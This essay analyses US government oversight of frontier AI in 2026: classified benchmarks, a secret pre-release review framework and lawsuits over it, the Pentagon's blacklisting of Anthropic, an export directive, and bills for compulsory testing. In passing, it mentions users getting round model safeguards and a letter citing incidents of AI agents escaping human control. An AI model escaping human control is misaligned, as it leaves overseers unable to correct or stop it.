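President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos models had shown how good AI was becoming at finding flaws in software. The order directed national security agencies to create classified benchmarks, or standard tests, of a model's hacking ability and use them to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". It also directed officials to agree a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before anyone else. After that, "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, could get it before the public.

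The order classified the benchmarks but not the framework. WilmerHale noted that the order gave the government no veto over releases. It also noted that the classified layer was new, since CAISI's earlier arrangements with developers had no comparable component from the national security agencies.

About a week later, officials told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it reviewed while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources, identifies National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. CAISI was to keep testing and share its results inside the government. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, so the instruction may have had as much to do with a dispute over who should do that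 work as with security.

The pause was still in force in November, though the public lost less than it might have because CAISI had published little about American models. The institute's own government stopped its reports, and no company is known to have asked for that. The White House also interrupted UK AISI's access to new models in September. Critics who worry mainly about companies pressuring testers overlook that governments can threaten testers' independence too.

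Officials finished the framework by their 1 August deadline. A White House official confirmed this two days later but would not describe the contents, saying that the fact they were unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day, the White House went through the document with invited companies.

Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from the people who briefed Axios. It covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. During the review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log their access. Officials from several offices would take part. They encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, so the results should apply to the product people will use, but this also leaves the developer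 less time to fix problems.

### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records. It sued on 1 September. In its complaint, it asked for the framework's text, participants, terms of participation and legal authority, and expressly excluded the classified benchmarks and thresholds.

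The government soon produced 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, called the release "very partly" revealing. On 15 September the two sides filed a joint report narrowing the request to a few categories, including the framework's text and the documents naming trusted partners. At the start of November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had declined to hand over the key documents despite that agreement.

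Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's letter of 30 October and the accompanying index. The government had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and released none of them, not even in part:

| Records withheld | Pages | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity law, privileged government communications |
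| Draft executive order from May, which the government cites on legal authority | 7 | Privileged government communications |
| 28 messages to AI labs identifying trusted partners | 46 | National security, a cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

The national security claim is odd because that exemption protects only records the government has properly classified, and in August officials were treating the framework as unclassified. They may have classified it afterwards, or the official who spoke to reporters may have been wrong. The privilege claim also makes more sense for a draft order than for a finished document that officials had already shown to companies. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims in the documents it reviewed in early November, and no later step in the case appears to be public.

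The index shows that the government justified withholding the messages partly by saying it had derived the trusted partners from confidential customer lists. If so, early access probably went first to organisations that were already buying from the big labs. One innocent explanation is that developers know which hospitals and banks use their models. Still, this is the most concrete sign so far that the companies' interests shaped how the review works.

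### Which secrets are necessary?

The best argument for secrecy concerns the content of the tests. An attacker who knew what the reviewers check would also know what they overlook, and a developer who knew the questions could train a model to do well on them. The Next Web notes that governments routinely withhold security criteria for such reasons, but adds that knowing who conducts a review and when would help an attacker very little.

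Whether to publish the names of the trusted partners is a harder question. A list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking model would help anyone trying to steal the model. But leaving both the list and the selection criteria unpublished makes room for favouritism. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a hypothetical case in which the government gives one political party early access before an election and denies it to the other. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, though it would be difficult to detect under the present arrangement. The Federation of American Scientists suggests a reasonable compromise, in which NIST publishes the criteria for becoming a partner. A small software company could then check whether it qualifies without learning who the other partners are.

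Publishing the rules would also help allies. Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. This is a practical question for Britain after what happened to UK AISI in September, and answering it would not reveal any test items.

Aggregate results seem even safer to publish. The government could report how many models it reviewed, how many reviews took the full 30 days, and how often testers found a problem that the developer then fixed. NIST has already disclosed a rough total for CAISI's evaluations, with no obvious harm.

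The NNSA's work with Anthropic needed more secrecy than most testing. The questions that drew on classified knowledge, the judgments of Claude's answers and the risk indicators all had to stay private. The NNSA may have reason to withhold even a general verdict on each model. If it announced every reassuring result and then said nothing about a new model, people would guess that it had found a problem. It could avoid this by publishing a coarse rating for every model after a fixed delay, long enough for the developer to add safeguards, but would-be bomb-makers could still use a poor rating to work out which older model to look for.

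None of this explains why so much other information is missing. Anthropic could disclose how much of Claude's traffic the classifier monitors and what happens to users whose conversations it flags. The NNSA could say whether it is still testing Claude.

The main gap in the published test is the rate of false alarms, which is also the easiest gap to fill without secret information. Any university's nuclear engineering department could write the few thousand harmless questions about reactors, radiotherapy and arms control needed to measure it. Anthropic would only have to let the department run them through the classifier and publish how many the classifier flagged.

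## How much power should the state have over AI labs?

Publishing more would help outsiders judge a test, but the voluntary arrangements leave it to the company to act on the result. In 2026 the US government twice put heavy pressure on Anthropic, first with procurement law and then with export controls. Congress had not written either law to make AI safe, so both episodes bear on whether it should pass one for that purpose.

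### Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon

Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still barred them from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

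The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that the company would be designated a supply-chain risk. The designation is a finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it bars the supplier from defence work. The government had typically used the label for foreign adversaries (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March.

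Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. It said the Pentagon's proposed compromise contained legal wording that would let the military ignore the limits on both uses at will. The Pentagon replied that a supplier's restrictions could make a model fail during an operation. The democratic argument for the Pentagon's position is that elected officials and the law, not a software company, should decide how the military fights.

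It is reasonable to worry that a model might fail during an operation, but the Pentagon could have addressed that by buying a different one. Anthropic had stated its limits in advance, so the military would not have discovered them in battle. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, called the limits reasonable and said language models were not ready for fully autonomous weapons.

OpenAI soon announced its own agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly defended Anthropic's position, and he said that OpenAI's agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. But OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording and tied its limits largely to existing law and policy. Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even if the law changed or officials interpreted it loosely. Since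 the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's terms, its dispute with Anthropic was probably less about the two uses than about who would decide the limits on them.

### Two laws and two opposite rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and challenges to them go to different courts. The company therefore had to sue twice.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | Federal district court, San Francisco | Blocks the government-wide ban while the case proceeds |
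| 8 April | D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington | Refuses to pause the designation under the second law |
| 27 August | District court, San Francisco | Strikes down the designation under the first law and blocks the ban |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upholds the designation under the second law, 2–1 |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She based this partly on evidence that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with the company after the designation, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*. An official who believed that Anthropic might sabotage military software would probably not have kept seeking to work with it.

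The judges in Washington deferred more to the military. In April they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military purchasing during a conflict, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). In September the majority rejected the retaliation claim. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of constrained models shutting down unexpectedly.

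Much of the September decision depended on the meaning of two words, "manipulate" and "deny", in the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The law covers the risk that someone will sabotage a system or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its operation. Anthropic said Congress had meant hostile actors. The majority took "manipulate" to mean merely to operate or control skilfully, and "deny" to mean declining to grant something, so a supplier's motive did not matter. Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that the law was aimed at intentional subversion through deception.

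Her reading seems more natural, because the other verbs in the definition describe attacks. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise argues that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling lets the government use a protection against foreign espionage to coerce contractors. CCIA has an obvious interest in the outcome, but the worry applies to other AI labs as well. OpenAI, for example, promised to review how scientists at Los Alamos use its models. If it refused to allow a use and officials found the refusal unreasonable, the majority's reading might let them call OpenAI a supply-chain risk too.

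Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues in its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by 20 November, and for now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on that date that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

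### What happens to safety work in a quarrel

The dispute was about what the military could do with Claude, but Trump's order applied to every agency, including the one that tested Claude for nuclear risk. The Energy Department put all its contracts with Anthropic under review. But if the government distrusts a company, it has good reason to stop buying its products and even better reason to keep testing them, since the public will go on using them.

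The damage may have been small. The San Francisco court blocked the ban after about four weeks, and CAISI was still working with Anthropic in the spring. But CAISI had a separate testing agreement with the company, while the terms of the NNSA's arrangement are not public. A partnership that exists only because officials and a company find it convenient can end over an unrelated dispute.

Congress could fix this without giving anyone power over releases. It could make testing a legal duty of the agency and fund it separately, whether or not the government is a customer. Such a law would protect the testers from a president's quarrel with a company, but it would also need to require the company to cooperate. Without that requirement, Anthropic could still have withdrawn its cooperation in retaliation.

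### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive covering Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone in response. The concern was broadly that users could get round the models' safeguards. CAISI helped check Anthropic's fix, and the department withdrew the directive on 30 June.

Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before an American company sends sensitive technology abroad. The department can impose this requirement on a single company by letter, without publishing a rule. Its regulations also treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States as an export. A company with millions of online users can't easily tell which ones are foreign nationals. This is probably why an export measure cut off Americans too.

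The Center for American Progress concluded from such interventions that the administration had created a licensing system without calling it one. There is a good case that the June directive showed the need for a proper procedure. No published standard specified how well a frontier model had to resist misuse. The warning apparently came from another company, which may have been a competitor. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary rules on public comment and judicial review, so Anthropic had little recourse if the department was wrong.

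On the other hand, the improvised process worked fairly well. The developer fixed the fault, a technical body checked the fix, and the restriction ended in less than three weeks. A hearing might have taken longer. Compulsory testing before release might not have prevented the problem either, since British and American testers had earlier found some holes in Anthropic's filters only after deployment.

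A legal procedure can also prove weak. Congress had required notice and a chance to respond before a supply-chain designation, but Hegseth invoked urgent national security grounds and the D.C. Circuit upheld his decision. The June directive therefore supports a narrower conclusion than its critics draw. Officials need a way to act within days, and the most important rules govern what happens afterward. For example, an emergency order could expire after 30 days unless the department published its reasons and CAISI confirmed that the danger remained.

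### Proposals for compulsory oversight

The bills before Congress differ mainly in who would examine the models. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill in September 2025 to create a testing programme in the Energy Department. Developers would have to take part before deploying an advanced model, or face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill does not set a score that a model must reach. A House bill, H.R. 9965, would place an evaluation programme in the NNSA itself.

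The FRONTIER Act would require every very large AI developer to hire an independent private verifier, licensed by an under secretary, to assess whether its safeguards keep catastrophic risk acceptably low (Rep. Trahan's office, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Developers would also have to report critical safety incidents, and each violation could carry a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The bill defines catastrophic risk as the risk of materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage (Rep. Trahan's office, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

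The weak point is that the companies choose and presumably pay their verifiers, an arrangement that has caused trouble in financial auditing. The drafters seem to have noticed this problem. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, says Congress's audit office would report every year on whether the verifiers remain independent of the industry. It also says companies would have 72 hours to report an incident, down from 15 days in an earlier draft.

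*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned paper from November, would put federal employees inside the companies instead. Its plan has three parts:

- **Hazard levels.** NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would agree on levels of danger and the safeguards for each, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. They would publish these within six months.
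- **Embedded examiners.** Federal staff with full access to facilities and models would check safeguards while a model is being built. They would deal only with national security and would have no say over content moderation or business decisions.
- **Liability.** Defence contractors would have to disclose known risks. Companies that knowingly hid serious risks or recklessly ignored warning signs could face penalties for the resulting harm.

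The paper does not say whether an examiner could stop a release. In September, senators from both parties were negotiating a bill that would go further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a power to block unsafe models and a provision overriding state AI laws. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the commerce secretary might be able to require developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

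Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* says the draft would in effect make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model, and only when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) cites critics who object that this lets technology companies decide how many deaths are acceptable. The FRONTIER Act uses similar numbers, though, and any law that lets officials halt a product needs some threshold. A fairer objection is that the draft reportedly also requires the danger to be imminent, which officials might have trouble proving before an attack, particularly if the developer holds most of the evidence.

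None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends in January will expire, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects them to be more willing to legislate but says the White House may resist. Past attempts suggest that a modest bill has better prospects. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state proposals had made little progress, while those close to existing industry practice had become law.

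### Should testing be compulsory?

Supporters of compulsion point out that companies know more about AI risks than the government does. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) note in *AI is changing biological and nuclear risks; governance must change accordingly* that developers usually learn of serious risks long before governments can respond. A voluntary system depends on developers to share that knowledge when it is least convenient. In a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition asked Senate leaders for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits, citing that summer's incidents in which AI agents had escaped human control.

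The administration prefers voluntary commitments. On 29 September, Trump announced an accord in which leading companies committed to internal controls and outside audits, and he called it "morally binding". Steinbock (2026), in *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks*, objects that the accord has no effective means of enforcement. The White House has also argued that heavy regulation could slow innovation and help China, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

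Voluntary cooperation has advantages. Anthropic gave testers its classifiers' scores and a list of known weaknesses, which a company that feared a penalty might have withheld or shared only when legally required. But a law can require a minimum without preventing companies from offering more. Cooperation also worked best where the problems found were easy to fix. It is much less certain that a company would volunteer a finding that could stop a launch.

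The most serious objection to compulsion is that officials might abuse it, and the Pentagon dispute makes this more than a theoretical worry. During the dispute, Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked whether politics was driving national security decisions. An administration that called Anthropic's leaders "Leftwing nut jobs" could abuse a licensing power by failing a disfavoured company's model on secret grounds or quietly rushing a favoured company's model through.

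However, the government used these powers without any AI safety law. If Congress stayed out, officials would still have them, under procurement and export rules that contain little about AI and give courts limited room to intervene. A law requiring companies to submit models for testing, and testers to publish a summary, would add little to a hostile president's power. Letting officials block a release would add much more, and would require a published standard, a deadline and a quick appeal to a court. Congress could pass the testing law now and wait for better tests before considering a power to block releases.

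### Where the nuclear analogy holds

The November paper says that the United States should treat AI as it treats nuclear materials, dangerous pathogens and weapons systems. The analogy supports the general principle that more dangerous things need stronger safeguards. It also supports placing examiners inside AI labs, because federal inspectors work permanently at American nuclear plants, and an AI lab makes important safety decisions during training, long before an outside tester sees the model.

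Sorting AI models by hazard, as the Energy Department sorts nuclear facilities, fails first because the hazard is hard to measure. The department classifies facilities largely by how much radioactive material they hold, which an inspector can measure. Language models have no comparable quantity, so testers have to infer the danger from what they can get a model to do, and the answer changes if somebody finds a better prompt or gives the model new tools. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a federal proposal it reviewed relied on evaluation methods and certified assessors that do not yet exist. Six months is probably enough time to write down hazard levels, but not to establish which one a model belongs in.

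AI models are also harder to control than nuclear material. Guarding enriched uranium and plutonium prevents most attempts at a bomb, because both are scarce and hard to produce. But anyone who obtains a model's files can copy them perfectly, and some capable models are already free to download. American examiners could slow the spread of the most dangerous abilities by protecting the leading labs from theft, but they would have no authority over Chinese developers.

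Nuclear history also offers a reason not to put AI examiners in the Energy Department. The Atomic Energy Commission once both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Critics said that promoting the industry compromised the commission's regulation of it, and in 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave regulation to a separate body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Energy Department inherited much of the rest. It now uses OpenAI's models in its weapons laboratories and works with several AI companies on the Genesis Mission, so the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and H.R. 9965 would again make one agency responsible for both promoting a technology and examining it.

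Congress could let the department's weapons specialists run the tests and give a separate agency the authority to act on the results. This would address the department's possible objection that no other tester could replace those specialists on nuclear risks. ARI's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) similarly proposes that government examiners do the work at first, with accredited private verifiers assisting only once the market was robust enough to resist capture. The November paper calls its examiners independent but does not say which agency would employ them.
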